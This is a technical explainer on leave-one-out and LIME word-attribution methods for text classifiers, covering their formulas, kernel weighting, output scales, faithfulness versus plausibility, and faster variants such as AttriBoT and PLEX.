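# Leave-one-out and LIME: explaining a text classifier's predictions by removing words

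## Assigning a text classifier's prediction to its words

Leave-one-out and LIME are methods for explaining why a text classifier gave a text a particular label. Both remove words from the text and record how the classifier's output changes. Leave-one-out (LOO) removes one word at a time. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes many random subsets of the words and fits a simple linear model to the results. Both methods produce a number for each word.

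A text classifier reads a text and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. A classifier of film reviews may have only two labels, positive and negative. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "the band's courage in the face of official repression is inspiring", which its classifier labels positive. Suppose the classifier returns 0.98 for positive and 0.02 for negative. It predicts the label with the highest probability, and an explanation of that prediction has to account for the 0.98.

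Most current classifiers read tokens rather than words. A token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, mentions blood pressure readings such as 68/40, which break into several tokens. The classifier turns each token into a list of numbers and computes its prediction from them. Explanations generally still use whole words, because people don't read in fragments.

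An attribution score measures how much a word pushed the classifier towards or away from a label. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, put the scores on a scale from −1 to 1, positive for words that count in favour of the label and negative for words that count against it. If deleting "inspiring" lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.98 to 0.70, leave-one-out would give the word a score of 0.28. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, found an example of a negative score in a favourable review, "skip work to see it at the first opportunity". Their classifier was better at recognising the praise after they erased "skip".

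A score of this kind describes how one classifier treats a word in one text, though it is easy to misread as a fact about English or about the film. If a classifier has learned to treat a certain director's name as a sign of quality, the correct explanation of its output gives that name a high score, even if the result seems unreasonable.

Giving each word its own number also makes sense only to the extent that each word contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this the linearity assumption, without endorsing it. It fails whenever two words matter only in combination, so some researchers also score groups of words.

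Both methods are often called "post-hoc" because they explain what a classifier does with an input after it has been trained, without necessarily revealing how it works internally. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) contrasts this with transparency, where a person can follow the model's workings. He points out that post-hoc methods can be applied to opaque models without reducing predictive performance, but warns that their explanations can be plausible and still mislead.

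A "model-agnostic" method treats the classifier as a black box, submitting texts and using only the outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted this property partly so that the method would work on classifiers that had not been built yet. Some other explanation methods, such as Integrated Gradients, need the classifier's internal weights and gradients. Delaunay notes that companies that sell access to a model over the internet do not expose these.

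The "local" in LIME's name refers to the single text being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues require an explanation to match the classifier's behaviour only on that text and close variants of it. A word that matters a lot in one review may matter little across reviews in general, and vice versa.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the classifier relied on. Plausibility is how well it matches which words people think are important. Researchers have often treated the two as the same, which Jacovi and Goldberg argue is dangerous.

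They illustrate the point with an invented explanation system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly drove the prediction. It highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when the classifier is wrong. People who use this system will perform better at their task, because highlighted content words look plausible and highlighted punctuation looks like a mistake. The explanations are therefore useful, and they are most plausible when the classifier is right, but they are always unfaithful because the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier arrived at its output.

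Although this example is extreme, false explanations are a practical concern. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, worse than one that is obviously useless.

They conclude that human opinion should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since people who already knew how the classifier worked would not need the explanation. This leaves researchers without known correct explanations to compare against for most classifiers of interest. It is easy to compute how well an explanation agrees with the words human annotators marked as important, but this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

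Jacovi and Goldberg also think that a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness is unhelpful. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input where it is wrong. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose.

An implausible explanation can be valuable because it can reveal a fault in the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues compared two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier with the higher accuracy on held-out data was in fact much worse. The accuracy figures alone did not show this, but readers who knew something about the subject could see it from the words that LIME highlighted. A method designed to produce sensible-looking highlights would have hidden the fault.

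### Texts with words missing

A classifier learns from ordinary writing, so removing words can produce an out-of-distribution input, a text unlike those in its training data. Without its last word, the example sentence breaks off at "official repression is". LIME's copies are usually much more damaged. According to Pham and colleagues, they lack half of their tokens on average and often contain large grammatical errors.

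If the probability of "positive" falls after removing a word, the word may have mattered, or the classifier may handle the resulting unnatural sentence poorly, and we cannot tell which from the score alone. Work on images had suggested that unnatural inputs make attribution scores less accurate, and several groups of language researchers then supposed that the same holds for text. Replacing the word with a placeholder keeps the other words in position, but it does not obviously help, because, as Delaunay points out, the placeholder can be a symbol that the model never saw in training.

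Experiments are needed to measure how much harm this does in practice. The harm should be smaller for leave-one-out than for LIME, because removing one word changes the text less than removing ten.

### BERT and the usual tasks

Much of the experimental evidence concerns classifiers built on BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018 and trained to predict hidden words in a large body of text. To turn BERT into a classifier, researchers add a final layer that outputs label probabilities, then continue the training on labelled examples. Because BERT can predict hidden words, it can also propose a replacement for a word that an explanation method has removed. BERT is small and old by 2026 standards, and findings about it may not carry over to larger models.

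Three tasks recur. SST-2, derived from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contains about 70,000 sentences and phrases from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. MNLI and e-SNLI are natural language inference tasks, in which the classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In one e-SNLI item, a group of people is preparing hot air balloons for takeoff in the first sentence and cars for racing in the second, so the right label is "contradiction". e-SNLI also includes explanations by crowd workers, and Pham and colleagues use the words people highlighted to see which attribution methods match human judgment.

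The texts are short, around 20 tokens for SST-2 and 24 for e-SNLI. The BERT classifiers that Pham and colleagues trained were right on 92.7% of SST-2 items and 90.9% of e-SNLI items, and Ju and colleagues reached 83.9% accuracy with BERT on MNLI. Most of the predictions to be explained are therefore correct.

### Where the two methods come from

Explaining a prediction by removing part of the input is an older idea than current language models. In 2008, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko published a general method that explains a single prediction by assigning a contribution to each input feature. Pham and colleagues cite it as one of the sources of leave-one-out.

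A version for images followed in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, to find out whether an image classifier was recognising the object or its surroundings. One photograph shows a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face but left the ball visible, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the classifier's answer changed to "tennis ball". Researchers call this technique occlusion, and some use the name for the text version too.

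Researchers began applying both methods to neural text classification in 2016. Li and colleagues proposed erasure as a general way to study neural networks. They erased input words, single dimensions of the word vectors, and units inside the network, and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. They tested word erasure on three types of network trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Ribeiro and colleagues presented LIME at a data-mining conference in August 2016 and applied it to text and images.

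Some later papers, including one by Ju and colleagues, credit leave-one-out to Lipton's essay on interpretability. This appears to be a mistake that later papers have repeated. The 2016 version of the essay discusses LIME and saliency maps (pictures of which parts of an input most affect the output), but it does not describe leave-one-out. Neither does Lipton (2018), the magazine version that later authors usually cite, though it adds the complaint that without a rigorously defined objective, nobody can say which of LIME's settings are correct. The general idea of leave-one-out comes from Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, and its use on words in neural networks comes from Li and colleagues.

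### Two ambiguous terms

As an explanation method, leave-one-out removes a word from the input text without retraining the classifier. The term has two other meanings in machine learning. Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates accuracy by training a model on all the examples but one, testing it on the example held back, and repeating this for every example. "Leave-one-out" can also mean removing one training example and retraining the model to see how much that example influenced it.

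"Baseline" is the more troublesome term because papers about attribution scores use it in two senses. It ordinarily means a simple method against which researchers compare a new one. It can also mean a neutral input, or the neutral state that a removed feature takes on. For example, the baseline for Integrated Gradients may be a black image or a vector of zeros. *Back to the Baseline* (2025), which examines how rankings of attribution methods depend on this choice, uses the word in the second sense throughout. "Removal method" is a clearer name for what takes the place of a missing word, and leaves "baseline" for the ordinary sense.

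Leave-one-out and LIME are very common baselines for comparing explanation methods. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, list both among the established methods that newer work uses for comparison. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, call leave-one-out the simplest baseline in their experiments but still count it among the competitive ones.

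Convenience explains much of this. Neither method needs access to the classifier's internals, so the same code runs on almost any model that returns a probability. Leave-one-out needs only one query for the full text and one more for each word, which makes 12 for the sentence about the band. LIME typically needs hundreds, but even that takes little time on a fast classifier. Delaunay applied both methods to five models of a type that appeared in the autumn of 2026, which return label probabilities in a single pass and generate no text. Running 512 copies of an input with words removed took between 1.3 and 3.2 seconds.

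The method is harder to apply to chatbots and other models that answer in free text. Delaunay observes that such a model must write a whole answer for each copy of the text with words removed, and that a written answer has no single probability whose change the method could record.

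## How leave-one-out and LIME compute their scores

Leave-one-out takes one subtraction per word. Let f(x) stand for the classifier's output on the text x, usually the probability of the label it predicted. The score of word i is then

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x without word i)

The word "the" occurs twice in the review about the band, and each occurrence gets its own score because the method goes through the text one position at a time.

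A negative score means that removing the word raised the probability f gives. Its interpretation depends on which label that probability is for. Delaunay uses the label the classifier predicted, so a word with a negative score counted against the prediction. Li and colleagues use the correct label, so a negative score means the word made the classifier less likely to give the right answer. The two labels are the same when the classifier is right, but when it is wrong, the same word can have a positive score for one label and a negative score for the other.

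Scores near zero are harder to interpret. Delaunay describes a medical note with two warning signs, either of which is enough for the classifier to answer "immediate". Removing one sign barely changes the output because the other is still there. Both signs therefore score about zero, although together they determine the prediction.

### The choice of output scale

Many papers do the same subtraction on a transformed probability. *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) lists two common options. One is the plain difference between probabilities, which that paper uses. The other is a difference in information, which amounts to subtracting the logarithms of the probabilities. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) scores words by the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p),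 and calls this difference by an older name, "weight of evidence". *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which fits many removal-based methods into one framework, treats the log-odds version as the same analysis applied to a different output.

The numbers can differ a great deal, as these four cases show (using natural logarithms):

| Probability of the label before and after removal | Difference in probability | Difference in log-probability | Difference in log-odds |
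|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 → 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| 0.989 → 0.943 | 0.046 | 0.048 | 1.69 |
| 0.9999 → 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 4.62 |
| 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The removals in the first two rows change the log-odds by the same amount, but the change in probability is almost nine times smaller in the second row. This effect, called saturation, occurs because probability is an S-shaped function of the log-odds that flattens out near 0 and 1. A classifier that is nearly certain can therefore lose a lot of evidence before its probability changes much. Log-probability doesn't solve this, because near 1 it changes at almost the same rate as probability. It magnifies changes near 0, as in the last row, where the label was already unlikely before the removal.

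Log-odds have the opposite fault, giving their highest score in the table to a fall from 0.9999 to 0.99, which would make no difference to most users.

For leave-one-out on a single text, the choice of scale doesn't change the ranking of the words. Every score starts from the same f(x), and all three scales rise with the probability, so the word whose removal leaves the lowest probability ranks first on all of them. The scale matters when someone averages a word's scores over many texts, or compares a confident prediction with a less confident one.

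The choice between log-odds and probabilities matters more for methods that combine the outputs of many copies of the text with words removed. Delaunay tested this on KernelSHAP, a relative of LIME that also fits a weighted linear model but chooses the weights so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of dividing credit. He planted rules in the classifiers' instructions. When either of two triggers was enough to satisfy the rule, using log-odds recovered the interaction between them in 89.3% to 100% of cases, depending on the classifier, compared with 57.1% to 82.1% using probabilities. When the rule required both triggers, the two scales did about equally well. This fits the saturation account, since a classifier that has seen one sufficient trigger is already close to certain.

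### Erasing words from film reviews

Li and colleagues used a relative scale. They took S, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, which is zero when the classifier is certain of the right answer and grows as it becomes less sure. The importance of a word w is the average, over the test texts that contain it, of

(S(text) − S(text without w)) / S(text)

As written, this formula gives useful words negative scores, because removing a useful word raises S. The paper's tables give useful words positive scores, and their values fit the formula with its sign reversed. The reversed score can't go below −1, because S can't go below zero, and the lowest score in the tables is −0.90, while some positive scores exceed 100. On this reading, −0.90 means that erasing the word reduced S by 90%, and 104 means that erasing it made S about 105 times as large.

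The three classifiers were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. One was a standard network, one was an LSTM, which has gates that control what enters and leaves the summary, and one was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions. Li and colleagues trained them to choose among five labels, from strongly negative to strongly positive. On whole sentences, the bidirectional LSTM was right 52.6% of the time, the one-way LSTM 50.1% and the standard network 45.3%.

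The top words in each ranking are the ones a reader would expect. For the bidirectional LSTM they were "masterpiece" (104), "sweetest" (47) and "dreadful" (44). The one-way LSTM had the same top three, with scores of 32, 14 and 32. The standard network had "pathetic" (8.3), "dreadful" (6.2) and "brilliant" (5.6). Both LSTMs also gave weight to an exclamation mark in a favourable review, but the standard network did not.

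Li and colleagues concluded that the bidirectional LSTM is the most sensitive to sentiment words and the standard network the least, presumably because gates help a network focus on such words. The pattern holds for most of the words they list. For example, "wonderful" scored 9.5 on the bidirectional LSTM, 3.3 on the one-way LSTM and 0.7 on the standard network. An exception is "hated", which scored higher on the standard network (4.3) than on the one-way LSTM (3.5).

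The pattern may also come from the relative scale, because dividing by S inflates the scores of a confident classifier. If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.79, the score is about 22. The same drop from 0.70 to 0.50 gives a score of only about 0.9. A network that is more confident in its correct answers will therefore look far more sensitive to individual words, and readers can't distinguish this effect from better focus using the published scores.

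The negative scores are more informative, because they point to errors. Li and colleagues picked out four patterns among the words whose removal most helped the bidirectional LSTM:

- A word that usually carries sentiment describes the content of the film. One favourable review says that the film "evokes shame among all who are party to it", and "shame" scored −0.84.
- The context reverses the word's usual meaning, as in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".
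- The word falls under a "should" or in an ironic remark. "Enjoying" scored −0.81 in a complaint by a reviewer who kept thinking "i should be enjoying this".
- The sentence concedes a point before making the opposite one. The most negative score of all, −0.90, went to "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams".

In each case the network appears to have relied on the word's usual meaning, even though the rest of the sentence changed it. Overall accuracy would not have revealed this. But the analysis needs the correct labels, so it suits developers with annotated data rather than someone with a single new prediction.

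### How LIME scores a text

LIME replaces leave-one-out's single deletions with thousands of random ones. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes how the software released by LIME's creators processes a text, and the LIME package's documentation gives the default settings.

The package first lists the distinct words of the text, so the two occurrences of "the" become one entry. By default it splits the text at spaces and punctuation, so "band's" becomes two entries, "band" and "s". The review about the band has eleven words and, by coincidence, also eleven entries.

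LIME then makes copies of the text with words removed. For each copy, it picks a number between 1 and the number of distinct words, with every number equally likely, and deletes every occurrence of that many randomly chosen words. A mask, a list of ones and zeros, records which words remain in each copy. LIME uses 5,000 masks by default, and the first is all ones, representing the original text.

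LIME draws the number of words to remove before it chooses which ones. In a text of 20 distinct words, one copy in twenty therefore lacks exactly one word, and one in twenty lacks all of them. The version of *LIME* in Interpreto, a newer software library, instead removes each word with a probability of one half by default. Nearly all its copies lose about half their words, and a copy missing exactly one word out of 20 occurs about once in 50,000 draws. Interpreto also makes only 100 copies by default and works on the classifier's raw outputs (logits) rather than its probabilities. Two papers may therefore use "LIME" for rather different computations.

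LIME's default setting deletes every occurrence of a word at once. This suits classifiers that only count words, but it gives the word a single score even if it is praise in the first sentence and irrelevant in the last. The package's documentation recommends switching this setting off if the classifier uses word order, as BERT and its successors do. LIME then scores each position separately and replaces each removed word with a placeholder.

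The classifier processes all the copies and returns a probability for each. LIME now has a table with one row per copy, containing the mask, the probability and a weight, and it fits a linear model to this table. The model is called the surrogate because it stands in for the classifier around this one text. Its coefficients are found by minimising

Σ πⱼ (yⱼ − β₀ − β·zⱼ)² + λ‖β‖²

where zⱼ is the mask of copy j, yⱼ the classifier's probability for it and πⱼ its weight. The constant β₀ is the surrogate's prediction for an empty text. The last term makes this a ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. With λ at its default of 1, 5,000 copies and a few dozen words, Mardaoui and Garreau note that the penalty is small enough to ignore.

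A word's LIME score is its coefficient, which estimates how much the word's presence adds to the probability, averaged over copies in which other words are missing too. LIME can give nonzero scores to the two warning signs that leave-one-out scored at zero, because some copies already lack one of them, and removing the other then changes the classifier's answer. The coefficients vary somewhat at random when there are few copies, but with enough copies they settle near fixed values that depend on the classifier, the text and the settings.

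The LIME package scores the label with index 1 unless the user asks for another. In many sentiment datasets that label is "positive". If the classifier predicts "negative" for a review and the user keeps the default, the scores are still for "positive", so the words that contributed most to the prediction have minus signs.

### The objective and the limit on words

Ribeiro and colleagues present the linear fit as one case of a more general recipe. An explanation is the model g, out of some family of simple models, that minimises

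L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g approximates the classifier f on the weighted copies, and Ω measures how complex g is. For example, g could be a decision tree, with its depth as the complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues chose linear models and a complexity term that is zero for up to K words and infinite for more. An explanation with hundreds of small coefficients would approximate the classifier better, but they doubt that anyone could read it.

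Finding the best K words exactly is too slow, so the original paper selects them approximately with the lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes some coefficients to exactly zero, and then refits the model on those words by least squares. By default, the current package limits explanations to 10 words and chooses them differently. For up to six words, it adds them one at a time, each time keeping the word that improves the fit most. For more than six, it fits all the words once and keeps those with the largest coefficients. A word missing from a LIME explanation may therefore have a small nonzero score. Ranking every word requires raising the limit.

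### How much the damaged copies count

The weights are supposed to keep the explanation local, so that copies close to the original count most. LIME measures closeness by the cosine distance between a copy's mask and a mask of all ones. If a fraction t of the distinct words is missing, the distance is D = 1 − √(1 − t), and Mardaoui and Garreau give the weight as

π = exp(−D² / 2ν²)

Here ν is the kernel width, which controls how fast the weight falls as more words are removed. The package multiplies the distance by 100 and sets the width to 25, equivalent to a width of 0.25 on the original distance.

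For a text of ten distinct words, a copy missing five words is at distance 1 − √0.5 = 0.293. Squaring this gives 0.0858, dividing by 2 × 0.25² gives 0.686, and exp(−0.686) is 0.50. The same calculation gives 0.98 for a copy missing one word and 0.02 for a copy missing nine.

A text with half its words deleted counts about half as much as a nearly intact one. Since each number of deletions is equally likely, copies missing exactly one word, the only ones that leave-one-out uses, carry about 22% of the total weight, while copies missing five or more carry about 25%. LIME's scores are therefore only loosely local, since much of a score comes from the classifier's behaviour on fragments that nobody would write. The same applies to longer texts, because the weight depends only on the fraction of words removed, so a copy of a 100-word text that has lost 50 words also gets 0.50.

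The formula in the original paper and Delaunay's version both lack the 2 in the denominator. Without it, a width of 0.25 would give the half-deleted copy a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.50. Quoting a kernel width without the formula therefore doesn't fully specify the method. Mardaoui and Garreau call the width LIME's main free parameter and know of no principled way to choose it.

### Checking that the surrogate fits

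LIME returns coefficients even when a linear model describes the classifier poorly. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the text, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring the fit on the sampled copies and showing it to the user. The package returns this measure as R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a surrogate no better than always predicting the average. But it computes R² on the same copies used for fitting, which makes the surrogate look better than it is when there are few copies and many words.

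A fairer check is to draw new masks in the same way, perhaps another 1,000, run the classifier on the resulting texts, and compare its probabilities with the surrogate's predictions, weighting each copy as before. This requires extra queries but no human labels, because the surrogate is meant to match the classifier's predictions whether or not they are correct.

eli5's *TextExplainer*, another implementation of LIME, runs a check of this kind by default. Its surrogate is a logistic regression on single words and pairs of adjacent words. It reports weighted accuracy, meaning how often the surrogate picks the same label as the classifier, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart their probabilities are and is 0 for a perfect match. In the software's tutorial, a classifier sorts newsgroup posts into four topics and assigns a post about kidney stones to medicine with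 a probability of 0.995. The surrogate scores 0.986 for accuracy and 0.020 for divergence, so it imitates this classifier closely.

The tutorial constructs a classifier designed to defeat the method. It predicts "medicine" if the text contains the word "medication" or has an odd number of characters. The surrogate identifies "medication" but cannot represent the length of the text. The check reveals this failure, with accuracy dropping to 0.79 and divergence rising to 0.33. Adding a feature for whether the length is odd or even raises the surrogate's accuracy to 1.0 and lowers divergence to 0.025.

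A surrogate can score well and still give a wrong explanation. Another classifier in the tutorial reads sequences of four or five characters rather than words. The default surrogate reaches 0.92 accuracy and a divergence of 0.020 on it, which looks acceptable, but its explanation differs from the true one, which here can be read from the classifier's own weights. The copies were made by removing whole words, so the surrogate could not detect that only the first part of "medication" mattered. Removing individual characters instead makes the surrogate's task harder, and its accuracy falls to 0.56 with 5,000 copies but recovers to 0.86 with 50,000.

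Accuracy alone is an even weaker check. When the sampler changes at most three characters, the surrogate agrees with the classifier on 99.9% of the copies, yet the divergence is 0.71. Almost every copy is still obviously about medicine, so the surrogate could reach that accuracy by guessing "medicine" every time. According to eli5's documentation, a high score may mean only that the generated texts are too easy to classify, or that the weights make the neighbourhood too small to show anything interesting. So although a poor fit is a good reason to distrust a LIME explanation, a good fit shows only that the surrogate matches the classifier on texts with parts removed in that particular way.

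### The cost in queries

For a 20-word review, leave-one-out needs 21 queries, while LIME by default needs 5,000, one for each altered copy of the text. The number of copies is a setting that doesn't depend on the text's length, so the gap narrows for long documents. The difference also matters little for small classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

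Running LIME on a large language model can be expensive. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, estimate that explaining 50 texts with 1,000 copies each takes 50,000 queries and costs over 100 dollars on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They propose running LIME on a small, cheap model and using the resulting scores to explain the expensive one. This is only reasonable if the two models behave alike, so they first run a statistical test on up to 50 texts to check that the borrowed explanations keep at least 90% of the fidelity of explanations computed on the large model itself. Fidelity here means how well the surrogate matches the large model's outputs. After that, they borrow an explanation only for texts on which both models give the same answer.

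With GPT-4o as the target, this made LIME 8.7 times cheaper on average for film reviews but only 3.4 times cheaper for multiple-choice exam questions. Liu, Yu and colleagues also apply LIME to free-text answers. They run the model on each prompt with words removed and use the new answer's similarity to the original as the output to explain.

### AttriBoT

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) applies leave-one-out to a language model that answers a question from supplied documents, and scores sentences or paragraphs rather than words. A passage's score is the log-probability of the model's original answer given all the documents, minus its log-probability with that passage removed. Because the answer stays fixed, the model only has to process the input once in full and once with each passage removed, without generating new answers. With long documents and a model of 70 billion parameters,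 even this can take far more computation than producing the original answer.

AttriBoT combines several ways to reduce computation. The simplest is to store and reuse the computations for the text before a removed passage, which the removal doesn't affect because its language models read from left to right. This should halve the work, and in practice it made scoring about 1.6 times faster with almost identical scores. It doesn't work for BERT, which reads in both directions.

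Scoring whole paragraphs first, keeping only those with high scores (perhaps two out of ten), and then scoring the sentences in them reduces computation more. This assumes that removing a paragraph has about the same effect as the sum of removing its sentences one by one. On HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers draw on several Wikipedia articles, the two quantities had a correlation of 0.97 for Llama 70B, an open model from Meta. This is encouraging, but only a few passages matter to the answer in such tasks. The result is weak evidence about neighbouring words in a sentence, such as "not" and "good", whose effects depend much more on each other.

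AttriBoT can also use a smaller model from the same family to compute the scores for the large model's answer. Sentence scores from the 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. Alternatively, the small model can shortlist passages for the large one to score again. The ten passages that the 8-billion-parameter model scored highest included 85% of those that stood out in the large model's own scores.

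Together these methods made scoring more than 300 times faster, so that scoring the passages is about 30 times faster than generating the answer. At equal accuracy, AttriBoT also needed far less computation than ContextCite, which fits a linear surrogate much as LIME does. This comparison favours AttriBoT because "accuracy" here means agreement with the large model's exact leave-one-out scores, which ContextCite isn't designed to reproduce. The experiments show that leave-one-out can be approximated with little computation, but not whether it is the right thing to approximate.

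### PLEX

*PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) scores the words in a new text without removing any of them. It uses a small neural network trained to predict LIME's scores. BERT-type classifiers compute a vector for each word and one for the whole sentence, and base the prediction on the sentence vector. PLEX passes a word's vector and the sentence vector through the same small network and measures the cosine similarity of the results, which lies between −1 and 1. Training adjusts the network so that this similarity matches the word's LIME score. A second version is trained in the same way on SHAP scores, which are estimates of Shapley values.

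The training data still come from removing words. For each of four tasks (emotions, fake news, fake news about COVID-19, and signs of depression), Rahulamathavan and colleagues ran LIME on 400 sentences per class. This took about an hour, and training took about six more. Explaining a new sentence then takes a single pass through the classifier and the small network. On the emotion and depression tasks, that took around half a second. LIME or SHAP took 5.7 seconds with 256 thinned copies of a short sentence and 113 seconds with 8,192 copies of a long one.

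The paper says the computation time of LIME and SHAP grows exponentially with sentence length, but its experiment can't show this. It used 256 or 512 copies for ten-word sentences, 1,024 or 2,048 for twenty words and 4,096 or 8,192 for thirty, so most of the growth comes from the extra copies. By the paper's timings, the time saved makes up for seven hours of preparation after about 220 explanations at the slowest setting and about 4,900 at the fastest.

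PLEX's agreement with LIME depends on how it is measured. According to the abstract, PLEX agrees with LIME and SHAP over 92% of the time. On the emotion task, PLEX and LIME chose the same top word nearly 80% of the time, but their top two words overlapped by only 55% and their top three by about 50%. The 92% figure appears to be based on whether both methods give a word the same sign, which is a looser criterion. On the depression task, PLEX and SHAP gave the same sign to more than 75% of all words and to 98% of words with scores of at least 0.05 in absolute value.

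Rahulamathavan and colleagues also found that deleting PLEX's top words hurt the classifiers about as much as deleting LIME's, so some of the disagreement between the two methods may be over words that matter about equally. But PLEX learns from LIME's scores and has no independent way to correct their errors. It also needs the classifier's internal vectors, so it can't explain models available only as an online service.

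## What the scores mean when the classifier's rule is known

Nobody can say what the correct attribution scores are for a trained network, but when a classifier follows a simple written rule, we can calculate exactly what each method returns and compare that with the rule. Suppose a complaint of 30 distinct words contains "broken" and "refund". An AND classifier outputs 1 only if both words are present, and an OR classifier outputs 1 if at least one of them is. Both classifiers output 1 for the full text, and the other 28 words have no effect on either.

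Under AND, leave-one-out gives each word a score of 1, because removing either one changes the output from 1 to 0. Under OR, each word scores 0, because the remaining word keeps the output at 1, as with the two warning signs in the medical note.

LIME's scores come from copies that have lost many words. Let u be the share of words that a copy keeps. Adding "broken" to a copy changes the AND output only if "refund" is there, which in a long text happens with probability u. It changes the OR output only if "refund" is missing, with probability 1 − u. LIME averages these effects over all values of u. Each value counts in proportion to its kernel weight π and to u(1 − u), because copies reveal a word's effect only if some contain the word and others lack it. For long texts, the exact formulas of Mardaoui and Garreau reduce to

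AND score = mean of π·u²(1 − u) / mean of π·u(1 − u)

OR score = 1 − AND score

With a very wide kernel, π is 1 everywhere. LIME draws all values of u equally often, so the two means are 1/12 and 1/6, and each word scores 1/2 under both rules. The default kernel is π = exp(−8(1 − √u)²). With it, the means are 0.0530 and 0.0837, and each word scores 0.634 under AND and 0.366 under OR. For a text of 30 distinct words, the full formulas give 0.64 and 0.36.

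Under an AND rule, a word's LIME score is therefore the chance that its partner is still present, averaged over the copies LIME uses. Leave-one-out always keeps the partner, so it gives the word a score of 1.

### Narrow kernels and the ridge penalty

Narrowing the kernel moves LIME's scores towards those of leave-one-out. As the width approaches zero, copies missing two or more words lose their influence relative to copies missing one. That leaves the original text and the 30 texts with a single word removed, which is 31 outputs for a surrogate with 31 unknowns (30 coefficients and a constant). The surrogate can match all of them exactly:

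β₀ + (sum of all coefficients) = f(x)

β₀ + (sum of all coefficients) − βᵢ = f(x without word i)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives βᵢ = f(x) − f(x without word i), the leave-one-out score. This requires the original text to be among the samples, as it is in the LIME package. Without the original text, the single deletions determine the differences between the words' scores but not the scores themselves.

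The kernel has to be very narrow before this happens. In a 30-word text, a copy missing two words gets about 1/76 of the weight of a copy missing one when the kernel width is 0.01, and the default width is 25 times as large.

The argument also assumes no ridge penalty. As the kernel narrows, the weights of all copies except the original fall towards zero, while the penalty λ stays the same. Eventually the penalty affects the fit more than the single deletions do. The constant β₀ can match the prediction for the original text on its own, so the loss is smallest when every other coefficient is close to zero.

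At the package's default of 5,000 copies, about 167 copies of a 30-word text lack exactly one word, which is five or six copies per word. If these copies are spread evenly across the words, the two AND words score about 0.5 at a width of 0.01 and about 0.02 at 0.005, whereas leave-one-out gives them 1. An uneven spread also distorts the ranking, because the score of a word that is the only one missing in eight copies shrinks less than the score of a word with three such copies. Anyone who narrows the kernel to make LIME more local should therefore also reduce the penalty, or use leave-one-out instead.

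### LIME's scores with unlimited copies

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's coefficients settle near fixed values as the number of copies grows. Their analysis covers the default software except for the step that limits an explanation to a few words.

The theorem also gives a number of copies that guarantees this, but it is far too large to use. For outputs between 0 and 1, the number grows with d⁹·exp(10/ν²), where d is the number of distinct words and ν is the kernel width. For 30 distinct words and the default width, the theorem requires more than 10⁹⁵ copies to guarantee a total error below 0.1 with 95% probability. Such a text has only about a billion possible masks, so running the classifier on all of them would take far less computation.

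In practice, LIME needs far fewer copies. On a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times with 5,000 copies each, and the scores clustered around the predicted values. With 50 copies on a similar review, the scores varied widely. Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that their bound exaggerates the effect of text length, since a review with 52 distinct words gave equally good results.

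*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) proves a much milder bound for a related method, which searches for the best linear explanation that uses at most k features. The number of samples this method needs grows only polynomially with k and the required precision, grows logarithmically with the number of features, and doesn't depend on how narrow the neighbourhood is. But the bound doesn't apply to LIME, and it guarantees only that the explanation fits nearly as well as possible, which is weaker than guaranteeing that its coefficients stabilise.

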